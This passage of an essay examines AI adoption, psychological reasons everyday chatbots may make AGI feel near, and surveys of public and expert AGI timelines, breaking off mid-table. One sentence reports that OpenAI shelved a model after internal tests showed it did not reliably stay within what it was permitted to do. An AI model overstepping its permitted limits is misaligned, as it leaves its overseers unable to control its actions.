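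Use has probably deepened since then. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks the longer they have had it, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in that finding. Firms are adopting AI more slowly. On the same US Census question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that rate, 6 percentage points a year, it would take nearly five more years for half of all firms to use AI, and many of those might use it only a little. Adoption often speeds up after a slow start, however, so it could happen sooner.

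Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods could improve suddenly, but argue that this wouldn't transform the economy all at once, because people would still have to build products and change how they work. This seems right for hospitals, courts and factories, but much less convincing for AI laboratories, which build the tools, write the rules for using them and can start using them the same day. Anthropic, for example, handed much of its research to Claude within months. Slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't stop a research feedback loop inside a few companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

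Critics also question the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that AI's effects may come gradually at first, but argues that a slow transformation can still be completely different in kind from earlier ones.

### Waiting for an AI employee

Slow adoption could even produce a sudden change. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that firms might never make full use of the systems between chatbots and AGI.

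A chatbot is awkward to fit into a business because someone has to give it the right documents, connect it to the firm's software, check its answers and reorganise work around it. Developers are removing the limitations behind this, a process Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling". They can let it absorb everything a new employee would read, give it time to reason through a problem and let it use a computer as a person does. The result would be much like a remote worker. A firm could give it an account and assign it tasks without redesigning anything. If developers remove these limitations before firms have finished adapting to chatbots, AI's economic value could jump.

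Suppose a firm would need eighteen months to reorganise itself around a chatbot that would then save it £1 million a year. Its managers expect that in twelve months they will be able to hire an AI worker that saves £5 million a year and needs no reorganisation. The chatbot project would be obsolete six months before it was finished, so they sensibly wait. A year later, the firm's savings from AI go from zero to £5 million a year, even though the AI could have improved smoothly throughout.

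This directly challenges Christiano's claim that people will use the slightly worse system. It also suggests a different reading of the Census figures, since some of the firms that don't use AI may be waiting for something easier.

So far, though, many customers have paid for the awkward systems. According to Mediasat, OpenAI was bringing in $10 billion a quarter by late 2026, and Anthropic had made $17 billion in its latest quarter. Programmers in particular handed over much of their coding without waiting for a complete AI employee. The abstract in *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), a talk announcement from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By the end of 2026, AI could finish some week-long tasks, but the economy had not jumped in the way Aschenbrenner described.

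His argument may still hold for firms that have barely started. OpenAI plans to give each dot its own email address and later to let dots take notes and answer questions in meetings, which would bring them close to his remote worker. New human employees also get an email address on their first day, but Patel guesses they take about six months to become worth their cost. Much of what they learn in that time isn't written down. Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of knowledge will slow AI down too, because AI may have to learn it separately in each organisation. An AI that could learn on the job as well as a person would weaken their argument considerably.

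### What laboratories keep back

Customers can adapt only to what companies let them use. In its earlier statement, OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the risks of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits. OpenAI held back some of its strongest work in the autumn of 2026.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its own safety rules. The company released Astra, but only a small group of testers would get its full cybersecurity abilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Ordinary subscribers therefore see most of Astra's progress in mathematics or writing but much less of its progress in cybersecurity.

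Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October but shelved it after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within what it was permitted to do. This should somewhat reassure anyone who shares Brundage's worry about the burden of proof, because OpenAI acted on its own tests instead of waiting for the public release to cause harm.

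In October the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by another model that it hadn't released (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI, October 2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians could use the manuscripts to judge how capable the model was, which goes some way towards what Sutskever wanted. But because the model itself wasn't available, nobody outside the company could learn how it behaves with a billion users or start to reorganise their work around it.

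A rival might release something similar and close the gap, as we would expect from Christiano's argument about competition. That is less likely if every lab fears the same ability, or if governments forbid its release.

Withholding models can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a laboratory's systems improve by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is the recent pace. If it releases a model every two months, each is about 2.3 points better than the last. If it then releases nothing for eleven months, the next model is almost 13 points better. That jump is about as large as the gain from the first reasoning models, even though the laboratory's rate of progress has not changed.

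A constant delay has a different effect. If the laboratory always waits six months, customers see the same small steps as its staff, only later. But the distance between the best private system and the best public one depends on how fast the laboratory is improving:

| Delay before release | Gap at 14 points a year | Gap at 28 points a year | Gap at 56 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 points | 4.7 points | 9.3 points |
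| 6 months | 7 points | 14 points | 28 points |
| 12 months | 14 points | 28 points | 56 points |

If AI made the laboratory's progress four times as fast, a six-month delay before release would put its private systems 28 points ahead of its products. That is more than the gain of about 23 points from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

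## Why can everyday AI make advanced AI seem near?

Few people outside the laboratories see those private systems, so most people judge how close AGI is from the AI they have used and the futures they can picture. Psychologists and AI researchers have suggested several ways in which an everyday chatbot could make AGI seem near. Some have decent evidence, though nearly all of it comes from research on topics other than AI. One of the most popular explanations has done very badly in recent tests.

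### Judging by what comes to mind

In a typical English text, K is the third letter of a word about twice as often as it is the first. Most people guess the opposite, because words like "kitchen" come to mind more readily than words like "bake". Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, asked 152 people about five letters that are all more common in third place. Of those people, 105 thought most of the letters were more common in first place.

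People estimate how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which the two psychologists called the availability heuristic. It usually works because common things are easier to remember, but it fails when something else makes the examples memorable. In another of their experiments, people listened to a list of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 participants, 80 wrongly said that the list had more names of the sex with the more famous people.

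Everyday AI could distort judgement in a similar way. Someone wondering how soon machines will do most office work may remember the chatbot that wrote a difficult letter for them last week, but they have no such memory of the hundreds of tasks they never thought to give it.

The letter experiment held up well in a repeat published in 2016, the only one listed in FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online record of replications. About 2,900 people took part, and their answers leaned towards first place by half a standard deviation, a fairly large bias. But nobody can look up the correct answer to when AGI will arrive, as they can with a question about letters.

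Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge how likely an event with no track record is by trying to think of a story that leads to it. If a convincing story comes to mind, the event seems likely, and if none does, it seems close to impossible. They didn't test this idea.

Their example of floods shows that availability can also make people expect too little. They quote the geographer Robert Kates, who described people living on flood plains as "very much prisoners of their experience". These people seemed to prepare only for floods up to the size of the worst one they remembered. Someone who knows only chatbots may likewise find it easy to picture a better chatbot but hard to picture an AI that runs a company. Sutskever thinks even most AI researchers have this trouble.

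### Imagining that something will happen

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment in which 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the US presidential election, shortly before the 1976 vote. Students who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. Some students also had to explain the imagined victory, but this made no further difference, so imagining the result seems to have been enough.

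Carroll's other experiment had a more mixed result. He asked 93 students to imagine either a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

Later researchers found similar effects for personal events, such as committing a crime, winning a prize or catching a disease. But imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues found that when a disease's symptoms were vague and hard to picture, people who had tried to imagine it thought it less likely.

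If imagining an event once makes it seem more likely, imagining it repeatedly might make it seem even more likely. *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) tested this with 30 students. Each student listed familiar people, places and objects, which the researchers combined at random. The students then imagined a pleasant, unpleasant or neutral encounter for each combination, set within the next five years. The next day, they imagined half of these encounters four times and the other half once, then rated the plausibility of each on a scale from 1 to 5.

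| Type of encounter | Plausibility after imagining it once | After imagining it four times |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Unpleasant | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

Repetition clearly raised the ratings of the pleasant and unpleasant encounters, but the small rise for neutral ones could easily have been due to chance. The emotional encounters were also rated less plausible at first, and repetition only brought them level with the neutral ones. Repetition may have removed the students' doubts about these events rather than made the students expect them.

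If this applies to AI, the feelings a product provokes should matter more than how often someone uses it. A translator who keeps picturing AI taking all her work might gradually find that future more plausible. Picturing an AI that sorts her email a bit faster would probably have little effect.

Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) report that people believe more strongly that an imagined event will happen when it fits what they know about themselves and their past, and when it is familiar and easy to imagine. Before 2022, few people had any personal experience to connect with a machine that could discuss their work. Many now do, so "an AI colleague" is no longer purely fictional to them.

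### Whether the feeling of ease matters

Psychologists disagree about why availability works. People might judge something to be common because they remember many examples of it, or because remembering examples feels easy.

A 1991 experiment tried to separate the effect of how much people recall from that of how easily they recall it. It asked people to recall either a few or many occasions when they had been assertive. People asked for many occasions remember more of them but find the task harder. In the original studies, people seemed to base their judgments on the difficulty, and those who recalled only a few occasions rated themselves as more assertive. *The availability heuristic revisited*, a small experiment with 28 students, supported the same idea. The students gave the lowest estimates of how common something was when they thought an irrelevant part of the setting was helping them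 remember, and the highest when they thought it was making remembering harder.

Larger tests have given the effect much less support. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (2021) repeated one of the 1991 studies with 661 people and found no effect of ease of retrieval on how assertive they thought they were. An earlier repeat with a representative US sample of 1,323 people also failed to reproduce the result.

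The published literature as a whole is harder to interpret. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined many studies and found a moderate effect, even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a critic's reanalysis on a blog, argues that this correction was too weak. Of 128 published tests, 83 per cent had succeeded, but the critic's statistical model implied that only about 8 per cent of all the tests researchers ran would have succeeded. With a stronger correction, the average effect was close to zero.

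The critic seems to be right about judgements of one's own personality, since both large repeat studies failed. But ease of recall may still affect other judgements. Some of the stronger results concerned how expensive a shop is or what a trip to England is worth, and the critic suggests that ease may matter more when people have little settled knowledge. Most people know very little about when AGI might arrive, so ease of recall could affect their estimates, but this needs testing. It is safer to say only that everyday AI gives people more examples to remember, without relying on how easy remembering them feels.

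### From a first step to the whole journey

Examples of AI are also evidence of progress, and people may read too much into that evidence. For decades, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI researchers for what he called the first-step fallacy, which is treating an early success as the start of a path that must lead all the way to intelligence. He credited the phrase to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared the fallacy to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

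The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) took up the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. She gave three examples of systems that people had described as steps towards general AI: Deep Blue; Watson, an IBM system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*; and GPT-3.

Her first two examples still look right. Deep Blue's methods for searching through chess moves contributed very little to today's chatbots, and IBM spent years trying to make Watson a useful medical adviser, with disappointing results. GPT-3 is a much weaker example now. OpenAI built ChatGPT on its successors, and later models have done more and more kinds of work, so GPT-3 was a step towards far more general systems. It may still not have been a step towards AGI, if AGI needs something these models lack.

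In 2021 nobody could have been sure which of the three was different. A single success is weak evidence because it is consistent with many paths of progress. A long series of successes by related systems, such as the steady rise on Epoch's index, is better evidence. Dreyfus's objection is therefore weaker against a forecast based on that record than against someone who tried ChatGPT once and concluded that AGI was close.

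People who extrapolate from a few steps can also expect too little. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median answer was 2,250 among students who saw the numbers in descending order (8 × 7 × 6 and so on) and 512 among those who saw them in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The researchers concluded that the students multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest, without allowing for how quickly the product would grow.

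Progress in AI has compounded similarly on some measures. Suppose AI can do a one-hour task today and a two-hour task four months from now. Someone who expects another hour every four months would predict seven-hour tasks after two years. If the length doubles every four months instead, AI will be doing 64-hour tasks by then. Everyday experience could therefore make people too confident that progress will continue, yet lead them to underestimate how fast it will go if it does.

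### From one skilled performance to general competence

People also commonly overestimate what a system can do now by assuming that one ability implies related ones, as it usually does in a person. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) described this mistake in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. If a man says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that he knows roughly how far a person can throw a Frisbee and whether anyone can eat one. Brooks pointed out that a program of the time could label the photograph correctly without knowing either.

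That example no longer works, because an ordinary chatbot can now describe the photograph and answer all the questions about it. But Brooks's warning still applies to skills that almost always go together in people. The "jagged" abilities that Bengio and colleagues describe are an example, because anyone who met a human physicist would assume that the physicist could count the objects in a picture.

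The mistake is probably harder to notice now. In 2017, a user could discover how limited an image-labelling program was with a few extra questions. A chatbot can answer those questions and many more, so its user has much better reason to think it is generally competent. Its gaps may appear only when it has to do a whole job, with a week of connected decisions and nobody checking each one. Few people test a chatbot this way before forming an opinion of it.

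### Fluent language

AI's use of language may mislead people more than anything else it does, because until recently only people could hold a conversation. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for key words and turned the user's statements into questions, so someone who typed that they were sad might be asked about being sad. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

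Modern chatbots are much more capable than early ones, so people have better reasons to be impressed, but many still conclude more than the evidence requires. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 Americans for *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), and about two thirds thought ChatGPT might have at least some capacity for conscious experience. People who used ChatGPT more often tended to attribute more consciousness to it.

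*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found across several studies that people who scored lower on objective tests of AI knowledge, such as a 25-question quiz, were generally more willing to use AI. They were also more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe at it.

The researchers argue that people who know less about AI are keener to use it when it does something that seems to need a human quality. For example, an AI that predicts whether people will laugh at a joke may seem to have a sense of humour. Someone who knows how such systems find patterns in data can see how it might make the prediction without a sense of humour. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, people who knew more about AI were keener to use it.

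People who find AI magical may not also expect AGI soon. Another result was that people who knew less about AI generally thought it was less capable than people who knew more did. A person can be amazed that a machine writes a poem and still doubt that it could do their accounts. The study measured willingness to use AI but not when people expected AGI, so it can't show how awe affects forecasts.

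### "Near" and "far" thinking

Psychologists use the term psychological distance for how far away an event feels, whether because it is years away, in another country, likely to happen only to other people, or unlikely to happen at all. According to construal-level theory, people think about something more abstractly the more distant it feels. A year before a friend's wedding, a guest might think about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

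Robin Hanson used the theory in a series of blog posts to explain why people think so differently about the present and the future. He wrote that people in "near" mode notice practical details and exceptions, while people in "far" mode think in simple, sweeping terms and trust grand theories too much. People used to think of AGI in far mode, as they did starships, but now they deal with everyday AI in the same practical way as they deal with email. According to the theory, the effect works in both directions, so thinking about AI in concrete terms should make it feel closer.

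The evidence for the theory behind this explanation is in serious doubt. Calderon (2020) described failed attempts to repeat its findings about unlikely events, and noted that the effect was smaller in larger studies. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) then reported a much bigger test, in which 78 laboratories recruited 11,775 people, mostly young, in 27 countries and regions.

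Participants read a list of ordinary actions and chose between two descriptions of each. For locking a door, the options were the concrete "putting a key in the lock" and the more abstract "securing the house". To test distance in time, the researchers told some people to imagine doing these things tomorrow and others next year. This test repeated a 1998 study of only 32 people. Other participants imagined a nearby or distant city, a similar or dissimilar person, or a likely or unlikely event.

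The usual measure of such effects, d, is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. A positive d here means greater distance led to more abstract answers, as the theory predicts.

| Type of distance | Effect in the original study | Effect in the multilab test |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | No direct original | 0.03 |
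| Similarity to oneself | No direct original | −0.27 |

On average, people who imagined next year chose 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, and those who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09. Ignoring ties, a random person from the next-year group would have a more abstract score than a random person from the tomorrow group about 52 per cent of the time. If the effect had been as large as in the original study, this would have been about 74 per cent. People describe others more kindly when those others resemble them, and the abstract descriptions also sounded nicer. Once the researchers allowed for this, the negative result for similarity disappeared.

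When Calderon and colleagues asked, people said next year felt much further away than tomorrow (d = 0.98), but this distance barely changed how abstractly they thought. A failure to feel the distance therefore can't explain the weak result. The questionnaire could also detect changes in abstraction, since earlier checks found a large effect (d = 1.42) when researchers directly asked people to think abstractly. But it covers only some of what the theory means by abstraction, so another measure might find a larger effect.

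A separate project suggests that the problem goes well beyond one questionnaire. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), the summary of a conference talk, reports that researchers chose 20 published studies at random and repeated them with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate. A summary gives less detail than a full paper, but the random choice of studies makes this result hard to dismiss as bad luck.

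These findings remove the main scientific support for the claim that everyday AI makes AGI feel close by moving people from "far" to "near" thinking. However, the multilab test examined only whether distance leads to abstract thinking, while this claim requires that concrete experience leads to a sense of nearness. Nobody has shown that this second effect is absent for AI, but after the audit there is no good reason to assume it exists.

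Several simpler ideas are still plausible. People do feel that some events are closer than others. Hanson may be right that people discuss the distant future in sweeping terms, perhaps just because they know few details about it. Availability doesn't depend on construal-level theory, so using AI could still make AGI seem nearer by giving people more examples to remember.

### When everyday AI makes AGI seem further away

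Familiarity can make a product seem dull. Psychologists use the word habituation for a response that weakens with repetition. When Apple put the voice assistant Siri on its phones in 2011, talking to a phone was a novelty, but many people now use such assistants mainly to set timers. If the same happens with chatbots, each new one may impress people for a few weeks and then seem ordinary. The students in Szpunar and Schacter's experiment, however, found emotional events more arousing after imagining them repeatedly, though a few repetitions in one day are very different from years of use.

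Mistakes are another reason to think AGI is far off. Someone who has heard that a chatbot is brilliant may test it on a subject they know well. It does fine until it confidently gets a detail wrong, and they decide it is a toy. A programmer who uses it every day sees more mistakes, but learns to catch them and gets enough useful work out of it to forgive them, and so may think much better of the same system.

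In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let some people watch a statistical model make predictions before they chose whether to bet on the model or on a person. Those who had seen the model make errors were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. A chatbot that makes occasional mistakes could lose people's confidence in the same way, although it is very different from a forecasting model.

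People may also stop counting a task as AI once a computer can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is known for saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess once seemed to be one of the highest forms of human thought, but after Deep Blue won, many people decided that it only needed fast calculation. If people redefine intelligence after every success, AGI will always seem about as far away as before.

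Tesler's remark suggests that people give AI too little credit for what it has achieved, whereas Dreyfus thought researchers gave it too much. Which of them is right depends on the task. People had good reason to stop treating chess as evidence of general intelligence, because a program that beat the world champion could do nothing else. Dismissing a chatbot's ability to write code, explain a contract and plan a holiday would be harder to justify, because a single system does all of these.

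Finally, AI can't easily change people's expectations if they don't notice it. In late 2024, the polling company Gallup asked nearly 4,000 American adults whether they had used a product with AI in the past seven days. Maese reports in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* that 36 per cent said yes, 50 per cent no and 14 per cent weren't sure. Yet 99 per cent had used at least one of six kinds of product that commonly contain AI, such as weather, navigation or shopping apps. Gallup therefore concluded that 64 per cent didn't realise they were using AI.

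That figure depends on Gallup's broad definition of AI, which covered any computer system that can do tasks normally requiring human intelligence. Someone could reasonably not think of a weather forecast as AI. More strikingly, 35 per cent of the people who said they hadn't used AI that week had used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa. Chatbots have become far more common since the survey, so the share may well be lower now. But the difference between using AI and recognising it still matters, because an AI system that silently chooses a driver's route gives the driver no memorable example of AI.

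### What these effects predict together

None of these experiments and surveys measured when people expect AGI to arrive, so the predictions below about how near it feels are all extrapolated from findings, or in some cases only arguments, about other subjects.

| What someone experiences | Likely effect on how near AGI feels | What the evidence is about |
|---|---|---|
| Memorable examples of AI at work | Nearer | Letters in words and lists of names |
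| Often picturing AI in their own life | Nearer, if the picture is emotional | Elections, football and imagined encounters |
| A series of better products | Nearer, but perhaps not near enough if progress compounds | Quick multiplication; Dreyfus and Mitchell offer arguments |
| Fluent or skilled answers | Probably nearer | Beliefs about consciousness and willingness to use AI |
| Thinking of AI in concrete terms | Little or no reliable effect | Descriptions of everyday actions |
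| Visible mistakes | Further away | Bets on a statistical model |
| Familiar products and solved tasks | Further away | Mostly anecdotes |
| AI hidden inside other products | Little effect | Whether people recognise that they use AI |

These effects could easily cancel out across a population, so a survey might find little change in the average even if many people had changed their minds. Differences between groups should be easier to find. AGI should feel nearer to people who watch AI do much of their job than to people who encounter AI only in maps and shopping apps. The views of daily users should increasingly differ from those of people who tried a chatbot once and caught it in an error. A striking new product should have its largest effect soon after launch, before people get used to it.

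Sensible guesses about how people respond to AI have been wrong before, so these predictions need proper tests. Tully and colleagues asked 36 executives at a large European insurer which customers they would target with new AI products. All 36 chose people who know more about AI, although the studies found that people who know less are usually more willing to use it.

A good test of whether everyday AI makes AGI seem near would ask about AGI in more than one way. In Carroll's football experiment, imagining a good season changed whether students expected the team to get a major bowl invitation, but not how many games they expected it to win. Using a chatbot might likewise make someone more inclined to agree that AGI is "coming soon" without changing the year they predict it will arrive.

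## How near do people think advanced AI is?

Researchers have asked people about advanced AI in many ways, and the typical answer ranges from two years to never, depending on the question.

### Answers from two years to never

The shortest estimates come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, runs to track American opinion. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes a supplement to the survey that 1,099 US adults completed between May and July 2023. The Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports their median guesses for how long it would take to create the first AGI (two years), the first human-level AI (five years) and the first superintelligence (five years).

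These answers make little sense on the usual definitions, by which AGI and human-level AI are roughly the same thing and superintelligence is far beyond both. The medians put AGI three years before human-level AI, and superintelligence no later than human-level AI. The researchers deliberately left the terms undefined to see how people responded to them. Many respondents had probably never thought about the phrase "artificial general intelligence" and may have taken it to mean something like a good chatbot.

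The survey's design probably made the dates earlier in two more ways. The medians exclude people who thought the milestone would never happen. The questions about dates also came after many questions about the risks of AI and about which AI systems and companies respondents had heard of, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and AlphaGo. Respondents had therefore just been thinking about AI's best-known successes, which should make advanced AI seem nearer if the availability heuristic applies here.

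Some people think that AI has already become sentient, meaning that it can have good and bad experiences. In the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, 18 per cent of respondents thought so in 2021. The share was 20 per cent in 2023, according to the short summary version of *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, and 17 per cent in late 2024. The share hardly changed while chatbots were spreading to hundreds of millions of people.

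Reports on the later waves include less about dates. The institute's account of the 2024 wave is mostly about how to recruit respondents, but it repeats that Americans expect general AI and superintelligence within two to five years. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another wave and a supplement in 2025 but gives no expected dates.

Swedes seemed far more sceptical. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults and received 1,026 responses between June and October 2024. They asked whether AI would ever produce machines able to do "all types of jobs" as well as people can, and whether it would ever produce superintelligent machines that people couldn't control. Anyone who answered yes then chose the period in which they expected this to happen.

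| Expected arrival | Machines that can do all jobs | Uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| 6–10 years | 8.3% | 6.4% |
| 11–15 years | 6.7% | 7.6% |
| 16–20 years | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| More than 20 years | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Never | 71.6% | 66.1% |

The median Swede expected machines would never do all jobs as well as people. But if we leave out those who said "never", as the AIMS researchers did, the median is 11–15 years. The paper's abstract places AGI more than 20 years away, which is misleading because only about a fifth of those who expected it chose that answer.

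More Swedes expected an uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that could do every job. These answers are compatible, since an AI in a data centre could escape human control without being able to repair a boiler, but they suggest that "all types of jobs" is a very demanding phrase. Fors Connolly and colleagues say their wording may have made people more sceptical, and point out that AI researchers also give much later dates when asked about occupations instead of tasks. Only a quarter of the people they invited replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

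Americans given a detailed description of advanced AI were much less likely to rule it out. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted in the week to 5 October 2025. The pollsters described "Expert-level AI" as systems that work independently and match skilled experts across a wide range of tasks, such as research, medicine and law. "Superhuman AI" would far exceed the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

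Three quarters of respondents thought someone would develop Expert-level AI, and 15 per cent thought something would prevent it. For Superhuman AI, the figures were 67 and 23 per cent. When asked for a date, very few people chose "never". They disagreed widely about when, but expected Superhuman AI much later than Expert-level AI. The description they were given may have made them more confident, since it named well-known companies already trying to build such systems.

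The survey also told respondents that many AI researchers think Expert-level AI could lead to Superhuman AI within months or even weeks. Few respondents agreed, although most of the Americans surveyed expected AGI or something close to it.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Jason Jones and Steven Skiena of Stony Brook University asked nearly 500 American adults about AGI in March 2021 and a different group of about the same size in April 2023. They described AGI as a computer system able to do any intellectual task a person can, according to Stony Brook University's *What does the American public really think of AI?* (2024). OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The 2023 group believed more strongly that people could build AGI. They were also more opposed to giving it human rights, but no more or less keen to see it built.

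The result is consistent with ChatGPT having made AGI seem more achievable, but other events in those two years could also explain it. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 a month before the second survey, and news about a proposed pause in AI development soon followed. With only two surveys, we also can't tell whether opinion was already changing before ChatGPT. And someone can become more confident that AGI is possible without expecting it sooner.

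The researchers also changed how they found respondents. They used Google Surveys in 2021, but Google closed it in late 2022, so they switched to Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. Both services offered representative samples. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) show why the switch matters in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. In November and December 2024, they gave the AIMS survey to 1,099 people from their usual sources and 1,510 people from Prolific's "Representative Sample" option.

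| | Usual sample | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Had held a conversation with an AI or robot | 29% | 64% |
| Had no experience of AI from the survey's list | 48% | 16% |
| Thought sentient AI was possible | 35% | 41% |
| Thought sentient AI already existed | 17% | 11% |

The two groups differed significantly on 82 per cent of the questions. On whether sentient AI is possible, a question similar to the one about AGI, the Prolific group was six percentage points more likely to say yes. Both groups answered in the same weeks, so a new product can't have caused that difference. Some of the apparent change between 2021 and 2023 could also come from the switch to Prolific. Pauketat and colleagues found that age, income, politics and experience of AI didn't reliably explain the differences between their two samples, so a statistical correction might not solve the problem.

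The main AIMS surveys allow a cleaner comparison, though they ask about sentient AI instead of AGI. The Sentience Institute surveyed 1,232 Americans in late 2021 and 1,169 others between April and June 2023, using the same method apart from one minor change in wording. The 2023 respondents expected sentient AI at significantly earlier dates, with a median estimate of five years away.

This is better evidence that AI came to feel nearer over the period, but it still doesn't isolate ChatGPT's effect. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, drew wide attention by suggesting that one of the company's language models was self-aware. His story could have affected answers about sentience more than ChatGPT did. Curiously, in 2023 people expected sentient AI to arrive sooner than they had before, but they were hardly more likely to think it already existed.

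### Whether people who use chatbots expect AGI sooner

To learn how everyday AI affects how near advanced AI seems, we would want to compare the arrival dates predicted by frequent users, occasional users and people who have never tried a chatbot. The surveys described here provide only indirect evidence.

In Sweden, how much people thought they knew about AI was almost unrelated to when they expected machines to do all jobs. The correlation was 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who rated their knowledge more highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later (0.14). People who expected one of these two milestones early usually expected the other early too (0.70). The dates people gave for machines doing all jobs and for major medical breakthroughs were also moderately correlated (0.43). Some people may have a general feeling that AI is moving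 quickly or slowly, although a habit of choosing the earlier answer boxes would produce the same pattern.

Bryson Gillette also tested people's knowledge by asking which of 16 things AI could already do. Among high scorers, 86 per cent thought someone would develop Expert-level AI, compared with 59 per cent of low scorers. Among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 71 per cent did, slightly below the average for all adults. High scorers used AI about as often as everyone else. Using AI, feeling knowledgeable about it and knowing what it can do are therefore different things, and a survey that measured only one of them could easily mislead.

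The 2023 AIMS supplement recorded both how often people interacted with AI and when they expected AGI. The institute has published the data, so anyone could check whether the two are related without running a new survey. The measure of use is poor, however, because it covers "AI or robotic devices" that choose their own behaviour, which one person might take to include ChatGPT and another a robot vacuum cleaner. A correlation also wouldn't show which came first, since people who already expect AI to change their working lives have a good reason to start using it.

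### What researchers and forecasters expect

AI researchers also expected human-level AI sooner after ChatGPT's release. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023, fourteen months after a previous survey with mostly identical questions. Their expected dates for human-level performance were one to five decades earlier than before, depending on the question. The 2047 date that Sarma and colleagues cite comes from the 2023 survey. It is the year by which the researchers gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task. They put the chance at 10 per cent by 2027. In the survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026, the 50 per cent date was 2042.

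Some of the first change may have come from recruitment, since the 2023 survey covered six leading AI publication venues and the previous one covered only two. Still, the researchers' dates moved in the same direction as the public's. Their 50 per cent date was 24 years away in 2023 and about 16 years away in 2026, so it came about eight years closer in three years.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming AGI arrived by then, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute defined AGI strictly, as AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

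Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100 makes the experts' date earlier, much as leaving out "never" does for the public's. If AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, and a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 given that it does, its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5). AGI would then become more likely than not some time after 2050.

Volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus, who can update their forecasts as often as they like, predict much earlier dates. The site's two best-known questions concern "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system", which must meet a higher standard. The dates from December 2023 come from the Sentience Institute, and those from July 2026 from Metaculus's own list of questions.

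| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | Time remaining | First general AI system | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
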